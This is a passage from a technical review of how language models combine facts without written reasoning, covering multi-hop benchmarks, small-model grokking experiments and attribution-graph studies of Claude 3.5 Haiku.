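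The older experiments don't show which account is right. Liu and colleagues read back-patching as a boost to weak early recall, because it puts later, richer states into shallow layers. Biran and colleagues read it as extra time for the second look-up. Under either reading, back-patching should repair failures. Other work that Liu and colleagues cite is harder to reconcile with a purely sequential process, since models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed their knowledge of the first fact. The evidence best fits a mixture, in which models rely on the bridge more for some questions than for others.

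### How many unwritten steps current models can manage

The models in these mechanistic studies are small or several years old, and newer ones do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models that had to answer without writing a chain of thought. Most of the questions chain facts through numbers. One question is who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year you get by adding the atomic number of technetium to 1900. Each question template has many answers, so a model that always gave the most common one would score below 5%.

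| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini figures are less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of Gemini's replies and marked any response that returned reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went undetected.

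Shortcuts in the questions may also explain some of the rise in inversion with longer chains, since a model that uses a shortcut can reach the answer without first finding the bridge. In Liu and colleagues' data, Llama 3 8B answered 41% of the four-hop questions for which it knew every fact (275 of 672), while far more capable models were close to guessing on Greenblatt's four-hop questions. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because Greenblatt didn't restrict the scores to questions whose facts the models knew, but the contrast suggests that many four-hop questions in MQuAKE have shortcuts.

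The Opus 4 and Gemini figures in the table were obtained with a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60% to 46% on two hops and from 34% to 18% on three. The extra tokens give the model more positions at which to work in parallel, but they add no layers and no information about the problem. The model must therefore have had enough layers for the questions it answered correctly only with the count, so a shortage of layers can't be the whole reason for failure. Without the extra positions, the model may have found the bridge too late or not at all.

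Greenblatt's other tests separate the effect of needing several facts from the effect of having to use them in order. Claude Opus 4.5 could add two recalled numbers, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died, with 85.7% accuracy. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, its accuracy dropped to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's dropped from 89.0% to 36.0%. A model can retrieve the two numbers in parallel, but it can't look up the element until it has their sum.

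Chaining was much easier when the prompt supplied the facts. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table of all possible values for each hop and repeated the problem and the tables several times. The model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop questions. Attention can then find each result by matching text, much as an induction head does, so the model doesn't have to retrieve the fact from its weights.

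GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, goes further. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, September 2026) compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts that call for an immediate answer. In one group of questions, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A city's international airport is named after this inventor, and the versions of the question identify the city in different ways.

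| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The furthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with "the longest river flowing through Ulm" for the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Albert Einstein's birth city for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani ran each version 20 or 50 times, so the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, but the drop to 20% is large. The rough estimate from all the prompts is that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Subramani wrote many of the questions for the test, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training, and OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens. However, the test measures only answers, and Subramani allows that Astra may skip steps on some questions, though probably not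 on most.

The gain may come from the looped design that OpenAI reportedly uses in part of Astra. Subramani suggests that looping gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. In effect, a looped model does on every run what Biran and colleagues did by hand with back-patching. If Astra finds a bridge late in one pass, the layers that hold the second fact can use it in the next pass, so looping could help without adding much depth. But no experiment has isolated looping as the cause, and according to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model.

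*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a broader test covering 37 benchmarks, suggests a similar jump. It measures tasks by how long they take people. Without written reasoning, Astra probably completes half of the tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. Astra made clear gains on tasks that need steps in sequence, including multi-hop look-ups. The estimate is rough, partly because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which leaves little room to measure its limits. A time horizon also doesn't translate into a number of hops. Subramani points out that the questions Astra gets wrong would take a person who knew the facts less than two minutes to answer.

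Anthropic has reported a similar change in its own models. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is "much more capable" than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This claim is about problem-solving in general, so it doesn't establish how many factual steps the model can chain together. Lindsey gives it as one reason to monitor models' internal activations, since their written reasoning may show less of how they reach an answer.

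## How training teaches a model to combine two facts

When researchers train a small model from scratch on invented facts, they know which facts and combinations of facts are in its training data. They can therefore check that the data does not contain the answer to a test question, which is rarely possible for a pretrained model.

Most of these studies follow a design that Wang, Yue and colleagues introduced in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024). They created 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and gave each entity 20 relations that lead to randomly chosen entities, which produced 40,000 single facts. A two-step question has three tokens (an entity *e₀* and two relations, *r₀* and *r₁*), and the model must predict the answer, *e₂*. The training data included every single fact, but its two-step questions drew on only 95% of them.

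In-distribution composition means answering a new question by combining facts that the model has already seen in other combinations. Out-of-distribution composition means using a fact that the model has seen only on its own. Suppose training included questions about the language spoken where the Eiffel Tower stands and the currency used where the Louvre stands. Asking which currency is used where the Eiffel Tower stands would then be in-distribution, but it would be out-of-distribution if "France's currency is the euro" had appeared only as a single fact.

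### Composition long after memorisation

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer with about seven two-step questions for each in-distribution fact. After 14,000 training steps, it answered over 99% of its training questions correctly but had never scored above 9.2% on new in-distribution questions. After roughly 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on the new questions was close to 100%. Researchers call this late improvement grokking and first saw it in small algorithmic tasks such as modular addition, which a later section covers. Out-of-distribution accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

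The length of the delay depends on the ratio of two-step questions to facts in the training data. With 18 two-step questions per fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting the training questions. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio did not shorten the delay in this way.

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and activation patching to compare the model before and after grokking. After grokking, the lower layers find the bridge entity *e₁* and hold it at the position of *r₀* in layer 5, and the upper layers combine it with *r₁* to find the answer. The bridge was already readable at that position long before grokking, but changing the activation there had little effect on the answer. The model was probably recalling most answers whole, without combining two facts.

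The model may switch methods because working in two steps requires storing less. Memorising everything means storing the 40,000 single facts plus about 274,000 two-step answers, while working in two steps requires at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. Training usually includes weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and so favours the more compact solution. Consistent with this explanation, stronger weight decay made grokking happen sooner.

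### Why the second fact needs another copy

The two-step method needs two copies of a fact because of the limit on depth described earlier. In a two-step question, France becomes available only in layer 5, too late for the lower layers to look up its currency, so the upper layers need their own copy of the fact. Storing that copy doesn't reduce the training loss if the fact never serves as the second step during training.

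Wang and colleagues found the correct bridge and second relation in layer 5 even on out-of-distribution questions, so the failure occurs in the second look-up. Their model also learned to compare two entities, for instance by age, and could do so with out-of-distribution facts. The lower layers can look up both ages in parallel because neither depends on the other.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the two positions separately. The table shows what their model learned.

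| First fact | Second fact | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | In-distribution | Correct after extended training |
| Out-of-distribution | In-distribution | Correct later still |
| In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Never correct |
| Out-of-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Never correct |

A model learns to use a fact in the second step only if training questions use that fact there. When Ye and colleagues removed certain facts from the second step of all training questions, the model failed new questions that needed those facts there, though it could still use them in the first step.

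In August 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined what the upper layers learn from single facts (*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*). The model has found the answer to a one-step question by layer 5, so the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. A single linear map from layer 5 to the last layer reproduced this conversion almost perfectly for one-step questions, but worked much less well for two-step ones. The researchers then trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, supplying each entity and relation as internal activations instead of tokens. Accuracy on questions with an out-of-distribution second fact rose substantially, even though this training included no two-step questions. This is better evidence than the linear fit because the researchers changed the proposed cause and observed the effect.

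Another solution is to give the lower and upper layers the same weights, as in the looped designs described earlier, so that both steps can use the same stored copy of a fact. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing weights helps. In Zhang and colleagues' version, accuracy reached 97% when only the second fact was out-of-distribution and 84% when both were. But sharing weights is not always enough. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained a looped model with only two to four two-step sentences per fact, and its accuracy on out-of-distribution questions never exceeded 1.2%. The lower layers can look up the euro on the second pass only if the first pass outputs France in a form they can use.

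### One entity, many representations

"The country of the Eiffel Tower" and "the country of the Louvre" both lead to France, but the model may represent France differently in each case. Zhang and colleagues tested this by patching a two-step question from the training data. They replaced the layer-5 activation for the bridge entity, which links the two facts, with an activation from a single fact about the same entity. If the upper layers treat the two activations as the same entity, the answer should not change.

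Early in training, the model rarely gave the same answer after the swap. Swaps from in-distribution facts began to succeed at about the time the model learned to answer new in-distribution questions. Swaps from out-of-distribution facts succeeded later, as the model learned to use those facts in the first step. Random noise in the same place lowered accuracy, so the model's answers did depend on that activation.

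Ye and colleagues ran the complementary test, changing the entity. They moved an activation from one question into another and counted a success only if the model applied the second question's relation to the first question's bridge. For example, moving the activation for France into a question about Japan's capital should produce "Paris". While the model was still memorising, these swaps almost never worked, although the logit lens could already decode 92.1% of in-distribution bridges.

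The timing suggests that alignment, meaning similar activations for the same entity in different contexts, helps the model combine facts. But the model also has to learn the look-up that uses the aligned entity. In larger models and on three-step questions, Ye and colleagues saw alignment level off early while accuracy was still rising slowly.

### Teaching the model that France is France

A model may represent "France" differently when it produces the word as an answer than when it reads it in a prompt. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained models only on single facts, with no two-step questions. They then took the activation that follows a prompt such as "Eiffel Tower, country" and inserted it in place of "France" in "France, currency". The models could not produce "euro" from it.

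Their remedy, the identity bridge, adds training examples in which each bridge entity is both the input and the correct output, so "France" gives "France". When there was only one possible first relation, models trained this way correctly answered nearly all two-step questions, none of which had appeared in training.

To explain this, Lin and colleagues analysed a simpler model that assigns each input token a fixed row of scores and adds the rows:

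scores for (*e₀*, *r₀*, *r₁*) = row(*e₀*) + row(*r₀*) + row(*r₁*)

The single facts and the identity examples give France's row high scores for both "France" and "euro". The Eiffel Tower's row must have a high score for "France". Gradient descent favours rows built from a few shared patterns, so the tower's row takes on France's whole pattern, including the high score for "euro". The row for "currency" then raises the scores of all currencies, and "euro" scores highest. For a large data set with one relation per step, Lin and colleagues proved that this model answers every two-step question correctly when trained with the identity examples and gets every one wrong when trained without them.

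The correct answers therefore don't show that the model works in two steps. The mechanism is the additive route to "euro" from the first section, in which the tower itself promotes the currency. Adding rows also works less well when a subject can lead to several bridges, because the first relation adds the same scores for every subject. Accuracy fell as the number of first relations rose from one to nine, both in the simple model and in standard transformers. Stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights restored much of the lost accuracy and brought the activation for "Eiffel Tower, country" closer to the one for "France". This similarity hints at two-step processing but doesn't establish it on its own.

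Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, found that the identity bridge produced no composition in a harder task with 20 relations and no two-step training questions. They had more success with a standard transformer when they repeated each individual fact with a placeholder token, which moved the fact to the position that the second fact occupies in a two-step question. The model then answered out-of-distribution questions as well as in-distribution ones. This required two-step training questions, and both in-distribution and out-of-distribution facts had to appear in the new format. When only the out-of-distribution facts did, the model still failed to combine them.

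Transformers without shared weights can therefore avoid the failure Wang and colleagues saw. It is less clear why the placeholder works, since the lower layers could in principle answer those examples too. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format makes the model more likely to process both groups of facts in the same way.

### Longer chains need more data and more layers

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, extended the training experiments to three and four steps. They trained GPT-2-style models on all the individual facts and a sample of questions, then tested them on new questions from the same distribution. The table shows the smallest training set they tried that brought accuracy above 80%, with its share of all possible questions in brackets.

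| Steps | 250 entities, 10 relations | 500 entities, 20 relations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 (80%) | 20,000 (50%) |
| 3 | 20,000 (40%) | 200,000 (25%) |
| 4 | 80,000 (16%) | 2,000,000 (12.5%) |

Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, although the description is based on three chain lengths. The number of possible questions grows even faster, so the model learns from a shrinking share of them. Most of the training data is needed because there are so many combinations of relations. When the first two relations were the same in every four-step question, 20,000 examples were enough instead of 2 million.

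The order of training also matters. A model that learned two-step questions first, then three-step and four-step ones, needed only 100,000 four-step examples, plus 132,000 shorter ones. Mixing the lengths from the start helped much less.

In a 12-layer model trained on four-step questions, probes could read all the bridge entities at the last token of the prompt, but not reliably anywhere else. Yao and colleagues then patched in activations from questions that differed in one entity of the chain. Replacing the first bridge entity lowered the probability of the correct answer most in layer 1, and replacing the second lowered it most in layers 2 and 3. Later entities mattered in higher layers. This is consistent with the model looking up each entity in turn as it moves through the layers. But the test measured only the drop in probability, so it is weaker evidence than Ye and colleagues' swaps,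 which had to make the model give a specific new answer.

Shallow models struggled with longer chains, as these accuracies on the smaller data set show.

| Steps | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Accuracy above 90% took three layers for two steps, four for three and five for four. Yao and colleagues also proved that, for some sets of relations, a model that answers *k*-step questions needs

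*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*)

layers, where *p* is the number of bits per value, *d* the width of the stream and *H* the number of heads. The proof assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on the starting entity. It supports linear growth in principle, but the bound is far too loose to explain the table. With 16 bits, 768 dimensions and 12 heads, it requires a second layer only for chains of more than about 1.2 million steps.

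### New facts in pretrained models

Researchers can fine-tune a model that already knows a great deal, training it further on invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and two versions of GPT-4o whom fictional people had married and where those spouses were born. The two facts in each chain appeared in separate documents, with 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-step question of where the person's spouse was born. The researchers tested the models on 243 other chains.

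The models could state each fact separately and could usually combine the facts when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to name the birthplace immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. Llama and Qwen also gave the correct answers no higher probability than answers shuffled among the questions, so there was no sign of partial learning in those two models.

The order of the layers could not explain this failure. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the chains should have had their facts in a usable order by chance. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama by training only its lower layers on the marriages and only later layers on the birthplaces, but it still failed. They then rewarded the model for representing the spouse in layer 10, which it learned to do for the training questions but not for new people. They suspect that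 the spouse's representation as an output of one look-up doesn't work as an input to the next. The identity bridge addresses this mismatch.

When both facts appear in the same training document, the model may learn a direct link from the person to the city. The successes described in the previous section for such cases therefore don't show that the model used the spouse.

Tests that pair an invented fact with a real one give clearer evidence. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, then asked questions that also required a real fact, such as who created that language. Without written reasoning, the model answered an average of about 20% of these questions correctly, compared with about 65% of questions about the real facts alone. No earlier text could have linked the fictional person to the answer, so the model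 must have combined the two facts to answer correctly.

The researchers leave open why a new fact combines with an old one but not with another new one. The reason may be that Llama, like the small models, can use an unfamiliar fact far more easily as the first step than as the second. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, found the same pattern even with shared weights. After fine-tuning on 2,000 new facts, their model could often use one immediately as a first step. When the new fact came second, the model found the right bridge but not the answer. Researchers could test this explanation in Llama by putting the invented fact second in the mixed test, where the model should fail if the explanation is right.

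### What carries over to pretrained models

When Yao and colleagues started from pretrained GPT-2, it still needed far more data for each added step. Compared with two steps, it needed ten times as many examples for three and a hundred times as many for four on the larger data set. The requirement grew similarly for models of up to 770 million parameters trained from scratch, though all of these models are tiny by current standards.

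A model's need to see a fact used as the second step may also help explain why pretrained models do much better when the middle step is a country than when it is a year. Ordinary text often mentions a place and then relies on a fact about its country, but less often mentions a person and then relies on what happened in their birth year. Ye and colleagues found that their model learned to combine a fact with others sooner if that fact appeared more often as a second step, but nobody has tested on a real training corpus whether this explains the difference between countries and years.

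Lin and colleagues argue that pretraining already supplies the identity bridge, since language models learn to repeat text. That can't be sufficient, because models as capable as GPT-4o can repeat names, yet they failed on Balesni and colleagues' invented facts. Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained models on real single facts. When this corrected a two-step answer, it also made that answer more likely after a prompt that left out the first relation, such as one asking where a novel was born instead of where its author was born. They interpret this as a direct link from subject to answer. But a model could also fill in the missing author, so the result doesn't rule out a bridge.

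Pretraining can be slow to teach a model to combine facts, even when the prompt contains all of them. *Physics of Language Models* tested this with prompts that gave three birth years and three statements that two people were born in the same year, so guessing would score 33.3%. Models from the largest training runs did slightly better than guessing, but most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also included 500 tokens of background text.

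Most of the small-model studies also train only on the final answer, while language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen compared these two training methods using looped models that pass the bridge to the second loop as a token embedding. When trained only on answers, their most reliable design reached nearly 100% accuracy on out-of-distribution questions and stayed there. When trained to predict every token, its accuracy peaked at 78% on average, then fell in most runs and ended between 14% and 86%. During the decline, the model still recalled both single facts but could no longer use the second one in a chain.

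## Tracing one answer from input to output with attribution graphs

Patching a whole activation can show that a model uses an intermediate result, but it doesn't identify the features that produced the result or the ones that used it. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method for tracing both on a single prompt. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others and to the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024.

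### Replacing the MLP layers

An MLP layer makes tracing difficult because one feature can affect a later one through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) addressed this with transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder is an MLP layer that is wider than the original and has few hidden units active at once. It takes the same input and is trained to produce the same output, and its hidden units serve as the features.

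Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If *xₗ* is the stream that the MLP in layer *l* reads, then

feature activations *aₗ* = JumpReLU(*Eₗxₗ*)

imitated MLP output at layer *l* = *D*(1→*l*)*a₁* + *D*(2→*l*)*a₂* + … + *D*(*l*→*l*)*aₗ*

The encoder *E* determines what activates each feature, and the decoders *D* determine what the feature writes at each layer. JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between the imitated and real MLP outputs, and a penalty keeps most features inactive.

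The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token. Training it took about 16 billion tokens of text. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for Google's open Gemma 2 model, which has 9 billion parameters, would take about 3,800 hours on one H100 chip.

Researchers build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for every MLP layer. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases. Small errors in early layers can grow as later layers build on them.

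To study one prompt, the researchers correct these errors by adding an error term at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the imitated one. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features describe the model's own mechanism.

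### Calculating an edge

With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. A feature's input is therefore a sum of separate contributions from earlier nodes, which can be features, token embeddings or error terms. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is

edge(*s*→*t*) = activation of *s* × weight(*s*→*t*)

The weight is the sum of the contributions from every direct path between the source's output and the target's input. Some paths stay at one position, while others pass through attention heads. For example, if a head gives the source's position an attention weight of 0.4, and the copied signal matches the target's encoder with a strength of 1.25, that path adds 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5 to the sum.

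The following invented numbers show the input to a feature that raises the logit of "Austin".

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Dallas feature | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Error term | – | – | −0.3 |
| Total input | | | 3.4 |

If the target's threshold is 1.5, its input of 3.4 exceeds the threshold and its activation is 3.4. Removing the Texas feature, whose edge is 2.0, would lower the input to 1.4. This is below the threshold, so the target would switch off and its activation would fall by 3.4, not 2.0. An edge measures a contribution on this prompt and is only a rough guide to the effect of an intervention.

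### Pruning, grouping and testing

A graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. In the example, the absolute values add up to 4, so the Texas feature accounts for 2.0/4 = 0.5 of the target's input. If the target in turn accounts for 0.6 of the input to the "Austin" logit, this path contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. With *A* as the matrix of scaled edges, the influence along paths of every length is

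*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, but often leaves hundreds of nodes.

The researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes. They group features with similar roles into supernodes by hand. A "Texas" supernode, for instance, can include a feature for Texas law and government, because only the link to Texas matters for this prompt. The researchers found no automatic grouping method that worked in every case.

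The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or activate a supernode's features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues chose their feature labels and groups before measuring these effects. They give most weight to changes in the model's output, because the procedure guarantees some of the predicted changes in features.

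These tests are coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect. They also kept attention patterns frozen, so the results leave out any effect a feature has on where later heads attend. In a broader check of pairs of features, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablating the earlier feature.

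### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows the two-step route, with Texas as the bridge entity. Dallas features activate Texas features, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then feed into features that promote "Austin".

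The graph also has direct positive edges from Dallas features to features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

Suppressing each group of features had the effects the graph predicted. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals, but it hardly changed the features for naming a capital. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the ones for naming a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model's answer was no longer a capital.

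For the most informative test, the researchers traced the same question about Oakland to find a set of California features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so the model must have used the new state to find the capital. The studies of smaller models in earlier sections mostly lacked this kind of evidence for causal use.

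*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this check is partly independent of the transcoder, because the features come from the substitute but the answer comes from the original model. If the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, the predicted answer would probably not have appeared.

The swap doesn't measure how much each route contributed to the original "Austin". The researchers chose how strongly to suppress Texas and activate California, and a strong enough change could outweigh the direct route from Dallas. Some other swaps needed a stronger injection, especially when the new features represented places other than US states. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the circuit.

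### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Haiku could have improvised this line and picked a rhyme only at the end, as the researchers expected, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that led up to it.

The attribution graph traces "rabbit" back to important features at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to the last word several tokens later.

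The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted comparison features, which lead to phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit".

In another test, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green" from a different poem. This changed the probability of the last word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time. One poem began with a line about the moon's gentle light. Its second line originally ended in "night", but injecting "rabbit" changed it to "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit."

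The interventions show that information at the line break can control both the ending and the words that lead to it. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the results don't establish that Haiku plans every rhyme. In the other poems, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned the rhymes.

Later work found similar behaviour in open models. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes trained on couplets predicted the coming rhyme more accurately from activations at the line break than from later positions in the second line. The rhyme became predictable in this way as models got larger. The probe results alone show only that the rhyme can be decoded from the activations.

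Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested whether rhyme features in Qwen3 models affect how the models write the second line of a couplet. They suppressed these features at the end of the first line and activated those from another couplet. In the models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the second line then ended with the new rhyme, and the words leading up to it changed too.

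How researchers choose the features matters for such tests. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the line-break experiment on open models far smaller than Haiku. It had no tool for building graphs from its transcoders, so it looked for features that directly write a rhyming word. A negative result from this approach would not rule out a plan stored in other kinds of features.

### What the graphs leave out

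Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are therefore a selected sample, and even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

One reason is reconstruction error. The transcoder for Haiku had a normalised error of 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the 18-layer model. Error terms fill in what the transcoder fails to reconstruct, but researchers can't interpret them or trace where they came from. For example, Haiku refused a prompt that hid a request for malware by scrambling its letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, so the graph didn't show how the model had recognised the request.

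Frozen attention hides other steps. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph linked the answer "B" to features marking the correct option, but it didn't show how the model had picked out 1945. Attention appears to make that selection, which a graph built on frozen attention patterns can't explain. The feature pairs of Kamath and colleagues, described earlier, provide part of the missing explanation.

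Standard graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku, for example, has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. When Haiku does answer, it may be mainly because the declining features stayed off, but the graph won't show them. Researchers can add inactive features if they already suspect which ones matter.

Each attribution graph covers one prompt. In a joint review of the method, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode describe the graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin without showing how it stores facts about states and capitals in general.

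Combining graphs is difficult because similar prompts can activate different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tested a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on similar questions that named different places. About 64% of the features carried over between prompts, with an overlap of roughly 80–92% in early layers and 0–50% in late ones. The paper also cites an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to analyse one prompt.

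A transcoder may also reach the right output by a different mechanism from the original model. Anthropic researchers have built toy examples of this, including one based on a network that computes absolute values. The interventions in the 18-layer and Haiku studies guarded against such cases. But when Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both the local replacement model and the original, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) and diverged much more over further layers.

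Cross-layer features complicate claims about multi-step reasoning because they can write directly to much later layers and so skip steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from single-layer transcoders had a path of seven nodes, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but it can hide a process in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other from layer to layer.

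*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested this in a toy model that computes logical functions by a known method. The transcoder could replace a circuit of several dependent steps with a sum of single steps and still match the model's behaviour. The usual penalty on active features can encourage this, because the replacement needs fewer of them. The paper also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

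This bias would be more likely to make the graph miss a real Texas step than show a false one, and the swap to Sacramento is separate evidence for that step. The direct edge from Dallas to Austin is less certain. It could reflect a shortcut in Haiku, or the transcoder could have merged two of the model's steps into one.

### A test on a known circuit

Several groups have rebuilt the method for open models. Anthropic released a library for it, and people had created more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the joint review. According to that review, the replications reproduced many of the original findings, though some parts were missing or uninterpretable.

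A circuit that researchers have already studied by other means provides a stricter test. Given a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a two-digit number greater than 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found in 2023 that certain MLP neurons promote later years and suppress earlier ones. Dunefsky and colleagues studied the same circuit with single-layer transcoders in 2024.

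Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features. The replacement model matched the original model's next token 59% of the time, with an average of 79 active features per token. Goodfire used the attribution graph for the starting year 1711 to select influential features, then varied the starting year and measured how each feature affected the logit of every possible ending.

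| Starting years that activate the feature | Effect on the predicted year |
|---|---|
| Most years | Promotes large numbers, especially above 60 |
| 6 to 14 | Promotes roughly 10 to 30, suppresses higher numbers |
| 11 only | Promotes numbers around 11 |
| Below 27 | Promotes low numbers, suppresses higher ones |
| Odd years | Promotes even numbers, suppresses odd ones |

The first feature helps with the task, but it depends much less on the starting year than the neurons found in 2023. For example, it promotes 62 even after 90. The features for narrow ranges look more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison. The feature that promotes low numbers works against the task, yet it was among the 15 most influential of 137 features. The odd-to-even feature was also active in phrases such as "pros and cons", which suggests it has a more general role in producing contrasts.

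The transcoder therefore recovered parts of the known mechanism but divided it up differently. Goodfire suggests that selecting features across many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The test measured only each feature's direct contribution to the logits, so it doesn't show whether changing these features would change GPT-2's answers as the graph predicts.

The joint review gives a possible reason for the difference. Transcoders are trained to preserve information but not the geometry of the model's representations, so they can split a smooth representation of numbers into many separate features. A later section covers this disagreement in studies of addition, including a trace of how Haiku adds two numbers.

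### Building circuits from neurons

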